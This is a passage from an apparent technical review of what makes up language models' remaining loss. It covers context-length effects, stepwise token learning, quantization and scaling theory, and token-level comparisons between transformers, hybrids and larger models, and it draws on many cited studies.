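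The agreement figures also overstate the fit, because they compare only top predictions, while loss depends on probabilities. On Wikipedia, the closest rule put an average of 39 percent of its probability on different tokens from the transformer, and on TinyStories 27 percent. Between Nguyen's smallest and largest Wikipedia models, the loss fell by 0.37 nats but the share of matching top predictions stayed at 68 percent, so that share did not reflect what the larger model had learned.

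In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer architectures. For each word in a set of web sentences, they calculated how common it is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. Together, these three quantities explained up to 98 percent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities for the words. During training, the models' predictions came to resemble the counts for longer word sequences more and those for shorter ones less, and this shift went further in larger models.

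The test words all came from single sentences, so the models had no distant text to use, and 98 percent is the best result among many snapshots. Even so, the remaining 2 percent is large enough to matter for the last nats. If log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, which is an invented but plausible figure, then 2 percent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 0.35 nats per word. The errors go in both directions, so they do not add 0.35 nats to the loss, but they are easily large enough to hide an effect of 0.08 nats, the estimated excess of the best public model.

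### Loss against context length

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context a modern model needs. They took tokens from stories, news, government reports, meeting transcripts and books that a model predicted correctly from the full text, with a clear margin over its second choice. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens of the context and lengthened this window until the model again gave the right answer with the same margin. A window of 96 tokens or fewer was enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The number of tokens that needed a longer window fell as a power of the window's length, more slowly in long documents than in short ones.

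Vakilian and colleagues tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly, which left out the ones that contribute most to the loss. They also ran a stricter test, in which the probabilities for every possible next token had to be close to those from the full context. In this test, models needed considerably more of the text, and at the tightest setting many cases needed either a short window or nearly all of the text. A short window is often enough to predict the right word, but its less accurate probabilities raise the loss.

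Scheibner and colleagues measured how loss depends on context length. They tested three public models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained on at least a hundred times less text than the others. They ran each model on about 30,000 passages from C4 and averaged the loss at each token position, up to 4,096 tokens for the public models and 2,048 for their own. They expressed loss per character and context length in characters.

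With fewer than 100 characters of context, the four models' losses differ considerably. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of them have almost the same loss, even though Qwen3 has several times as many parameters as the others. The fourth, the paper's own model, does slightly worse. None of the four curves flattens out, and the loss on web pages is still falling at about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested.

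If every character depended directly on only the 500 characters before it, an ideal predictor's loss would stop falling once the context reached 500 characters. Continued improvement at 10,000 characters means that direct dependencies reach that far, or that all parts of a document share a hidden property such as its topic. Scheibner and colleagues doubt that one shared property fully explains the improvement, because the text would then have to carry less than half a bit of information per character once the property was known.

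They also checked for long-range structure without a language model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given separation. One character gives a lot of information about another nearby, but this information drops steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and very slowly after that. On C4 it is roughly proportional to the separation to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in separation removes only about a quarter of it. On Wikipedia there is less of this information, and it falls off faster beyond 1,000 characters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the decay of similar correlations between tokens to predict how quickly loss falls with more training data.

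As the context gets longer, a growing group of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the others slowly falls. The two effects contribute about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues saw no group of highly predictable tokens forming at short distances, where the rules of spelling and grammar matter most. Their own model also learned the gains from long context most slowly.

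Counting predictors cannot use any of this, and their disadvantage grows as a document goes on. Verma and colleagues trained a model that sees only the two previous words on American and Arabic news articles, and its loss rose with distance from the start of the article. GPT-2, which could see the whole article, had no consistent upward trend. An earlier explanation of the rise, from the linguists Genzel and Charniak, splits the loss of an ideal short-sighted predictor into two parts:

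$$H(X \mid \text{recent words}) = H(X \mid \text{all earlier words}) + I(X;\ \text{distant words} \mid \text{recent words})$$

If the first term on the right stays roughly constant, the increase on the left comes from the second term, which is the information about the next word that only the distant text provides.

### What distant text supplies

Distant text could lower the loss through exact copying, the topic and style of the document, or latent state. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in six long books, using three models that accept more than 100,000 tokens. Lengthening the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss from 2.105 to 2.015 nats per token for one model, Yi, and by 0.085 and 0.108 for the other two. Yi's gain of 0.09 is about equal to the estimated excess loss of the best public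 model, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured with only about a thousand tokens of context.

When Hu and colleagues doubled Yi's context from 2,000 tokens, 53 percent of tokens became more predictable and 44 percent less so, so the changes were not confined to occasional plot twists that depend on an earlier chapter. The average improvement was largest for nouns, adjectives and the first token of a word, whose later pieces are easy to guess anyway. Tokens that were rare in the training data changed more than common ones. Tokens gained more when the extra text contained the same five-token sequence, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. This fits copying, and repeated names and stock phrases are obvious candidates for Scheibner and colleagues' nearly certain tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence contributes too, since the models' probabilities became sharper with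 longer context even when the top choice was wrong. But sharper probabilities lower the loss only if the models are right often enough to justify the extra confidence, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the improvement.

A more direct method is to compare the same token with and without the distant text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, computed

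$$\text{gain}(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{full context}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

with *K* at, for example, 64. They call *x* a key token if the gain is more than 2 nats and the model also gives *x* a log-probability above −2 with the full context. In a benchmark where a model has to look up a number from a long list of labeled lines, these two conditions separated the tokens of the answer from the surrounding words with 98.2 percent accuracy. In ordinary government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens gained more than 2 nats, and most gained less than 0.5.

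Fang and colleagues then compared nine models on LongBench, a set of tasks about long documents. The models' perplexity over all tokens in government reports was almost unrelated to their LongBench scores (a correlation of −0.18), but their perplexity on the key tokens alone was strongly related (−0.96). So the average over all tokens can hide a large difference in ability, much as Gwern and nostalgebraist both expected. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) likewise found that LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models with much longer context windows.

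Very distant text matters for few tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) repeated the key-token test on 50 government reports with a short window of 4,096 tokens instead of 64. Only 3,920 tokens qualified as key tokens, about 80 per report, and one report had none.

The lookup benchmark that validated the method tests copying, and so does the example Fang and colleagues use to explain it. In that example, the text says early on that Sarah has a dog named Buddy and much later that she is happy to play with Buddy. The distant text raises the probability of "Buddy" from 0.1 to 0.8, a gain of 2.08 nats. To predict the name, a model has to retrieve it from the earlier text, but it doesn't have to track any changes in the story.

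The 2-nat threshold also selects tokens that can be copied from earlier text more readily than tokens that depend on tracking state. Suppose Ruth lends Tom her umbrella in the first chapter of a novel, and in the ninth it rains and the text names the one who gets wet. Both names appear often in the recent pages, so a model without the first chapter gives each a probability of about 0.5. A model that has the first chapter and tracks the umbrella gives "Ruth" 0.95. The gain is 0.64 nats, and even complete certainty would bring only 0.69. A token can gain 2 nats only if the short context gave it a probability below 0.135, which is typical for a forgotten name or number but unusual when the choice is between two people already on the page. The key-token test would therefore miss most cases like this one, unless the recent text pointed strongly to the wrong person.

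Topic and style explain much of what copying does not. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, reproduced the curves of Scheibner and colleagues with a model of text that contains no facts at all. It starts from a grammar, a list of weighted rules by which a hidden symbol (something like "noun phrase") either splits into two other symbols or turns into a word. De Giuli assigns the weights at random. All documents share the same basic grammar, but each has its own version, in which every rule is set in one of two ways. A reader finds out how a rule is set when the document first uses it, and this is worth ln 2 nats of information. If *p*(*K*) is the number of different rules that have appeared in the first *K* tokens, the loss on the next token is

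$$L(K) \approx L_\infty + \ln 2\,\big[\,p(K+1) - p(K)\,\big]$$

New rules appear often at the start of a document and then less and less often, for the same reason that a long text keeps introducing new words at a falling rate. The loss therefore drops quickly at first and then keeps falling slowly. For OLMo 2 on C4, the fitted curve approaches a limit of 2.40 nats per token, and ten times as much context leaves about 23 percent of the gap to that limit.

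The fits are very good across several orders of magnitude of context, but they do not identify the mechanism. De Giuli read the data points off the published graphs by hand. Replacing ln 2 with a twentieth of that value fits equally well if the grammar has about 10,000 hidden symbols instead of 68. The curves for Llama and Qwen3 also keep falling where the theoretical curve levels off. The limit of 2.40 nats is better understood as a limit for a network with a billion parameters than as the entropy floor of web text, since GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token on C4 at 4.79 characters per token.

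The theory is still important here because it leaves out events that carry over from one sentence to another, such as an umbrella changing hands. It treats the sentences of a document as independent of one another once the grammar is known. A loss curve that keeps falling out to 10,000 characters would be expected if the reader only learned how a particular author writes. It would also appear if the reader were following the plot, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the loss alone.

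Much state tracking still requires access to distant text. If only the first chapter says who has the umbrella, a model that cannot use that chapter can only guess in the ninth. Often, though, the relevant text is nearby. In the short passage about Ruth and Tom, everything a model needs lies within the last twenty tokens, so a test for long-range dependence would classify the token as easy. A more informative experiment would keep the context length fixed and change one fact. If Tom lends Ruth the umbrella in the first chapter and every other word stays the same, the topic, the style and the names available for copying are unchanged, so only a model that tracks the umbrella should change its prediction in the ninth.

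## The order in which tokens are learned

A loss curve averages over millions of tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly. For example, if a thousand tokens each go from badly predicted to well predicted in one step, at a thousand different points in training, their average loss declines gradually. If real models learn this way, most of a good model's excess loss comes from particular tokens that it cannot yet predict, and researchers can try to identify those tokens. If a model instead improves slightly on all tokens at once, the last nats are spread thinly over the whole text, and no single skill would remove them.

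### Discrete skills under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out the first possibility. They use the word "quanta" for the separate pieces of knowledge or skill that a model can acquire, such as a fact or a procedure, and make three hypotheses:

1. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
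2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, so there is a best order in which to learn them. A larger or longer-trained model gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

A scaling law follows in a few lines. Let the $k$-th quantum on the list matter for a share $p_k$ of all tokens:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

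The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to one. Assume that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ until the model has that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has the average loss

$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. Here $a$ corresponds to the entropy floor, and the rest is excess loss, proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the parameter count $N$, and the excess falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it. The rarest quantum that reaches this minimum in $D$ tokens has a frequency proportional to $1/D$,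 so the excess falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, slightly more slowly than with parameters.

On the Pythia models they measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, which means that halving the excess takes $2^{1/0.083}$, or about 4,200, times as many parameters. The true factor is probably much smaller, because 0.083 describes the fall of the mean loss with no floor subtracted. Barkeshli and colleagues got nearly twice that exponent on Pythia when they allowed for a floor. Doubling the exponent to 0.166 reduces the factor to about 65, and the Chinchilla formula's exponent of 0.3473 reduces it to about seven.

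The list of quanta has a very long tail. At an exponent of 0.083, the first quantum is needed for 8 percent of tokens, the thousandth for one token in 22,000 and the millionth for one in 40 million. A model that has learned the first million quanta still lacks the quantum needed for 30 percent of tokens.

If one token in 10,000 depends on whether a character is alive, then by frequency alone tracking deaths would be about the 475th quantum, and a model would learn it very early. But this assumes that all quanta are the same size. A network with limited parameters does better to rank skills by the loss they save per parameter. If tracking deaths takes a thousand times as many parameters as a typical fact, it drops to about 280,000th. Gwern and nostalgebraist disagree, roughly, about this relative size. The quantization model can't be used to estimate it, because it fixes the size of every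 quantum in advance.

Michaud and colleagues checked the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, which appear with power-law frequencies. Each input is a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 is switched on and selects the subtask, and the correct answer is whether that subtask's three assigned bits among the last 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. In a small network, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, with the more frequent subtasks generally dropping first, while the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data are built to have the right structure.

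### The losses of single tokens

English text looks messier. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens from The Pile, the mixed text they were trained on. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added almost nothing to the mean. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats) dominated the mean. The model had given each of these tokens a probability between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 32.

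Many of those high-loss tokens are probably free choices by the writer, and scaling won't make them easy to predict. A token that depends on reasoning can have a much lower loss, such as the one bit a model loses by guessing between two names. Ranking tokens by loss would therefore miss many of the tokens that matter to the dispute.

Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens it dropped abruptly at one size, as in the artificial task, but more often it fell at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic, meaning that one quantum determines the prediction, and the second polygenic, meaning that several quanta each improve it a little. The distribution of losses also lacks the two separate peaks, for solved and unsolved tokens, that the artificial task would suggest. They concede that a simpler theory might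 treat all learning as smooth, and that even the abrupt drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size. Calling a gradual curve polygenic makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small drops can fit any gradual curve.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta. Their method groups tokens whose predictions would improve with similar changes to the model's parameters, assuming that the model uses the same machinery to predict them. They sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 groups, many of them coherent, including one in which the model continues a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2. This agreement is weak evidence about the last nats, because they used only the smallest Pythia model and only tokens that it already predicted with a loss below 0.1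 nats.

### A learning time for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, had the means to look at much larger numbers of tokens and runs. Working mostly at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, they trained over 110 models and recorded the loss of each token in a fixed validation set as training went on. To each token's record they fitted an S-shaped curve:

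$$\ell(s) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda(s-\tau))\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the position along training. The loss starts on a plateau at $\ell_{\text{after}}+\Delta$ and falls to a lower plateau at $\ell_{\text{after}}$. The token's learning time, $\tau$, is the value of $s$ at which the loss is halfway down. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fall more abrupt, and the middle 80 percent of the fall spans a length of $4.4/\lambda$ in $s$.

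A smooth power law could also arise because the optimizer gradually becomes less effective, or because each token's loss follows a power law. Wang and colleagues argue against both explanations using three runs that differed only in their random seeds. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same point in each run, which suggests that the timing depends on the token, not the run. The loss curves of single tokens also had plateaus instead of long power-law tails.

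What differs most between tokens is when the drop comes. Many have early learning times, and the number with later ones declines as a power law. If $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times and $g$ is the average shape of a single token's drop, measured as a rate, then the rate at which the whole loss falls is

$$-\frac{dL}{ds} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(s-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The loss falls fast when many tokens are near their learning time. Using one shape $g$ for all tokens, Wang and colleagues closely reproduced the measured rate of decrease for a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The method also worked when $s$ stood for the amount of data, in 50 runs of a small model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and when $s$ stood for model size, in 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. In four further tests with a tiny model and different vocabularies and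 mixtures of text, the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the rate.

That is good evidence that the smooth curve comes from the distribution of learning times, but weaker evidence that each token's loss falls in one step. Fitting a single S-curve to a noisy record finds the largest drop and misses any smaller ones, so a polygenic token would get a learning time too. Errors in the individual fits can also cancel when a million of them are averaged. To illustrate the pattern across training, Wang and colleagues chose single-token curves with a clear signal. Their result is compatible with the finding that most Pythia tokens improve at several model sizes if tokens typically have one big drop and some small ones.

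### Changing the order on purpose

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning times could be used to speed up training. They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and scored each training sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they restarted from step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring samples and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture. Unlike methods that select single tokens for training, theirs had to reweight whole samples, because a model must process everything before a token to predict it. A second version, which forecast each sample's future progress and adjusted the mixture during training, reached a speedup of about 1.12 times on a new model.

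Both gains are modest, and both come from a model far smaller than those near the floor. Experiments on synthetic arithmetic show more clearly which samples are useful. The model had to evaluate expressions made of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training, Wang and colleagues raised the share of examples with particular learning times. The extra examples helped most if the reference model had learned them at about the same stage. Examples it had learned much earlier or later helped little and occasionally did some harm.

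They also replaced the correct answers with random wrong ones in some of the examples that the reference model never learned, so that 5 percent of the training data had wrong answers. Over the next 10,000 steps the loss was almost the same as with correct answers, so the model was still learning little or nothing from the correct answers to these hardest examples.

This complicates an argument about the 200 million tokens in a large training set that might depend on whether a character is alive. Each wrong prediction changes the network's parameters. But if the model lacks some prerequisite, such as knowing which man "he" refers to, those changes may add up to noise, and the model would get less practice than the number of examples suggests.

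### From common words to code

Wang and colleagues compared the average learning times of different groups of tokens and found three trends. Frequent tokens were learned before rare ones. Tokens that need little context were learned before those that need a lot, and this trend continued up to tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context. The researchers measured the context a token needs as the shortest context that recovers 90 percent of the model's performance with the full text. General text was learned before specialized text, and code was learned last.

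| Kind of text | Place in the order | Median drop in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| General web | early | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | middle | 0.803 |
| Knowledge, English | middle | 0.792 |
| Knowledge, Chinese | middle | 0.829 |
| Questions and answers, English | late | 0.796 |
| Reasoning | late | 0.806 |
| Code | latest | 0.855 |

The right-hand column hardly varies. When the median token in a reasoning text is learned, its loss falls about as much as that of the median token on an ordinary web page. Tokens learned later therefore don't produce larger drops in loss, and they affect the average only through their number. Since fewer and fewer tokens are learned at later times, the same amount of further training reduces the average loss less and less.

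Michaelov and colleagues divide the shift from counts of short word sequences to counts of longer ones into three phases. In the first, overall word frequency becomes more influential. In the second, the preceding four words become more influential and word frequency less so, and in the third the balance settles. To test whether this depends on the type of network, they trained a transformer and two other types of network on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. After the first 80 steps, the log-probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or better at every step.

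The three simple quantities explain up to 98 percent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, but only near the peak of the first phase. The share they explain then falls, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but never below half. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, an explained share of one half leaves a typical error of 1.8 nats per word. Large models also begin to do better than small ones on standard tests during this last phase. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the large models are by then using more complex cues, but their data cannot identify the cues, because longer memorized phrases and a world model would both lower the explained share.

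### Rarity and depth

The order that Wang and colleagues found, with easy patterns first and reasoning near the end, supports Gwern's prediction less than it seems to, because the labels apply to whole documents. A worked algebra solution consists mostly of words like "so" and "therefore", symbols, punctuation, and numbers copied from the line above. Only a few tokens, such as the result of a multiplication, depend on inference. If the model learns the text late, that may be because its notation is rare. The name "Ruth" after "Only one of them got wet" also depends on inference, but it appears in an ordinary story, so it would count toward the early, general group whenever the model learned it.

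Rarity and depth are also hard to separate in principle. Wang and colleagues explain the power law of learning times with a model in which regularities form levels, each built from simpler ones below. Level $l$ has $a^l$ regularities, each occurring with frequency proportional to $q^{-l}$, where $a$ and $q$ are both greater than one. Eliminating $l$ gives a power law in frequency, much like the third hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues. But deeper regularities are always rarer in this model, so either depth or rarity could explain an observed delay.

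Wang and colleagues go beyond a plain list of quanta by assuming that a token is learned only when the last regularity it requires is learned. To predict "Ruth", a model needs to know that lending moves an object from one person to another, that umbrellas keep people dry, and that "one of them" refers to the two people just named. Each is common enough to learn early. But the model still learns the token only after it has learned the slowest of them, and perhaps only after it can combine them, which may be needed much less often than any of the parts.

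The synthetic arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because its designers could choose how often each level of difficulty appeared. They made expressions of ten lengths equally common. The model still learned the shortest first and the longest remained hard throughout, so expressions that took more steps of computation were learned later even at equal frequency. They then trained a second model on a mixture with far fewer long expressions. Among the 5,955 of 10,000 problems that both models learned, the order of learning in one correlated at 0.87 with the order in the other.

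Rarity is a factor even in this result. An expression with one operation has two numbers below 23 and one of three operators, so only 1,587 are possible, few enough to store in a table. More than seven million are possible with three operations, and the training set contained about five million expressions of each length. A model could memorize the short expressions but had to learn to calculate the longer ones. This is the crossover from memorizing to calculating in Gwern's argument about stored sums, and nobody knows where it lies in natural text.

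A better test on natural text would match tokens for frequency and for the context they need, then compare when reasoning-dependent tokens and other tokens are learned. Wang and colleagues report their three groupings separately, so we can't tell from their averages how much of the delay for reasoning texts would remain after such matching. The same problem affects comparisons of the tokens that a large model predicts better than a smaller one, because names and technical terms are both rare and learned late.

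### Gains that cancel

S-curves also suggest that once a model has learned a token it keeps it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found much more movement in both directions. They trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and compared the loss of each token at step $t$ with its loss at step $2t$. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change for token $i$, they measure how far the changes cancel with

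$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

$D$ is 0 if all tokens improve and 1 if gains and losses balance exactly. When one token improves by 1 nat and another gets worse by 0.9, $D$ is 0.95.

Loss falls quickly early in training, but the decline slows abruptly at around step 5,000. Over that transition, the average size of a token's change in loss, in either direction, shrank from 0.75 to 0.5 nats per doubling of the training steps, while $D$, the fraction of these changes that cancels out across tokens, rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The overall improvement is the average size times $(1-D)$, so it fell from about 0.375 to 0.025 nats per doubling. Smaller changes account for a factor of 1.5 in that decline and cancellation for a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues use the term zero-sum learning for this pattern, in which the model improves on some tokens at the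 expense of others.

They trace it to conflict between parameter updates. The update that would lower the loss on one token increasingly opposes the update that would lower it on another. For example, strengthening the shortcut "after *umbrella* and *got*, expect *wet*" lowers the loss in some passages but raises it in those where the person with the umbrella stays dry. The updates from these two kinds of passage oppose each other as long as the network treats their contexts alike. A network that represents who has the umbrella can improve on both at once. On this reading, the cancellation between updates pushes the network toward modeling latent state. But any other feature that distinguishes the passages, such as a memorized phrase or a difference in style, would also reduce the cancellation.

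After the slowdown, larger models improved faster. Each doubling of the training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9 percent in the 14-million-parameter model and 3.6 percent in OLMo 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Larger models also had more parameters that different tokens pushed in the same direction. Mircea and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions leave more room for changes that improve predictions of several tokens at once. Some of the cancellation is presumably fluctuation, because the cancellation weakens as the interval between the two measurements grows.

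A model can also keep using an early shortcut after it has learned what ought to replace it. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, and repeatedly tested it on 67 types of sentence pair in which one sentence breaks a rule of grammar. For 34 types, the model gave the correct sentences the higher probability both early and late in training, and for nine it went from wrong to right. For the other 24, it favored the incorrect sentences early on and, averaged over the last part of training, still did.

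Some of these errors are what counts of two-word sequences would predict. In one type, the incorrect questions begin with "What" and a verb such as "is" or "could", a very common pair, while the correct ones begin with "What" and a noun. Other failures may be due to flaws in the test, since Manna and colleagues found that several types use odd sentences, or different verbs in the correct and incorrect versions. Their model was also trained on far less text than a commercial one, and GPT-2 does considerably better on the same sentence pairs. But in most of the 67 types, the model's preference for the correct or incorrect sentences was settled by about step 6,000 of 30,800, and the rest of training reversed it in only nine.

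## Which tokens separate a larger model from a smaller one

Names and technical terms are rare, and models learn them late, so we can't determine what the last nats consist of from the order of learning. Another approach is to score the same text with two fully trained models and measure how much each kind of token contributes to the difference in loss.

### Subtracting losses token by token

The two models must use the same vocabulary, so that each position in the text gives one loss for model A and one for model B. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, subtract them at every position $i$:

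$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{A} - \ell_i^{B}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that B gave the real token a higher probability. If category $c$ makes up a share $s_c$ of all tokens and has an average difference $\Delta_c$, the total gap in loss is

$$L_A - L_B = \sum_c s_c\,\Delta_c$$

A category can therefore matter because it is common or because the models differ greatly on it.

Tokens must be grouped by a property fixed in advance, such as frequency or part of speech, and not by the differences themselves. Suppose B is better by 0.03 nats on average, and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The tenth of tokens on which B gains most then has an average difference of 0.91 nats. That tenth alone contributes 0.09 nats to the average, three times the whole gap, and the other tokens cancel most of it. An analyst who picks tokens by their differences can therefore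 always find a few that account for the gap, so finding them is not informative.

Another suitable way to sort tokens is by the average of the two models' losses. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare two ways of setting a network's parameters before training. The better method gained most on tokens of moderate to high difficulty and less on the hardest tenth, which were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict. The same probably holds for models of different sizes, since more capacity doesn't help predict a writer's free choices.

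### Recall from the context

Transformers use attention, which compares the current position with every earlier token and takes information from those that match. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have built more efficient networks that combine earlier tokens using weights that do not depend on the text's content. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of both kinds on The Pile to find out why the more efficient ones still had a higher loss.

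More than 10 million tokens were sorted into two groups. One group consists of recall tokens, each of which completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same text but occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" is a recall token the next time it follows "Tim". The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which any model has learned. Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text.

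| Model | All tokens (nats) | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 125 million parameters | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena, 158 million parameters | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| Transformer, 360 million parameters | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |

Hyena, a design without attention, has a loss on recall tokens 0.84 nats higher than the smaller transformer's. This adds 0.064 × 0.84, or 0.054 nats, to its average loss, which accounts for the entire gap. Across sizes and designs, Arora and colleagues attribute an average of 82 percent of the gap to recall tokens. The figures range from 40 to 100 percent, and at least one looks too high. They list 98 percent for a Hyena model with 358 million parameters, but the losses they report give about two-thirds. The main finding does not depend on this entry. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a lower loss on recall tokens than a Hyena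 model twenty times its size, 0.88 nats against 1.23.

The table also includes two transformers, one three times as large as the other. The larger one's loss is 0.15 nats lower, but recall tokens contribute only 0.064 × 0.08, or 0.005 nats, which is less than 4 percent of the gain. Even a small transformer is already good at copying from the text, so copying explains almost none of the gain from size, although it does explain why attention beats the lower-compute designs.

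Arora and colleagues closed 97.4 percent of the gap by adding a small amount of attention to the networks that need less computation. Developers have since built much larger hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer carries a summary of the text forward and updates it at each token. Li and Merrill compared two seven-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, the transformer Olmo 3 and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid, which share a vocabulary, data mixture and training recipe. The hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of token. Its advantage was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs and 0.024 on function words such as "of" and "the". The advantage remained larger on content words after Li and Merrill controlled for difficulty, frequency and repetition. On long sequences that repeat earlier text, the hybrid's advantage almost disappeared.

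In a comparison of models with one billion parameters, a purely recurrent network and a transformer had about the same average loss late in training. The recurrent network was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse on tokens that complete a repeated five-token sequence, but it made up for this by predicting new content words better.

### Rare words and names

Research on reading gives more direct evidence about model size. Psycholinguists call a model's loss on a word the word's surprisal. Oh and Linzen reported that surprisal from better language models no longer matches reading times more closely, and the words responsible show where some of the extra loss reduction comes from.

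Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models of up to 66 billion parameters predicts reading times for ten English stories and 67 newspaper editorials. Within each of the three model families, every increase in size made the predictions worse. They searched for the groups of words behind this trend and found mainly names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits (1.4 nats) between the smallest and largest models, more than over the whole text. On modal verbs such as "could", it differed by less than 1 bit (0.7 nats). The search probably exaggerates the contrast, because it picked out the groups with the steepest trends.

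People tend to read names more slowly than common nouns, but in Oh and Schuler's example, a large model gives "Presley" a high probability after "Elvis".

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, gave a simpler account based on word frequency. They divided the words of four English reading-time collections into five equal groups by frequency and found that larger models had the greatest advantage on the rarest group. In the Pythia family, model size made little difference to any group during the first 1,000 training steps. From step 2,000 onward the larger models had lower surprisal, and by the end of training the gap was steadily larger for rarer words.

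Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens to find out what information the larger models were using. Surprisal on the rarest words rose more for large models than for small ones, so the large models had been making more use of distant text. But they still predicted better with only nine tokens. Nine tokens are rarely enough to follow a story, so this part of the advantage must come mostly from what the larger models learned in training about which words go together.

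Data leakage does not explain the poor fit to human reading times. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found little overlap between the reading texts and two large training sets, and the effect persisted in models whose training data had almost no overlap with those texts. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found the best fit in models whose predictions resemble those based on counts of short word sequences.

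These results are evidence against a version of Gwern's argument in which larger models improve mainly by following a story the way readers do, such as by remembering which characters have died. If that were true, larger models' surprisal should match reading times better. In most of the English data it matches worse, which suggests that most of the gain comes from knowledge that readers lack. Better tracking of the story could still explain a smaller part of the gain, because the words that depend on it are too few to affect the overall fit.

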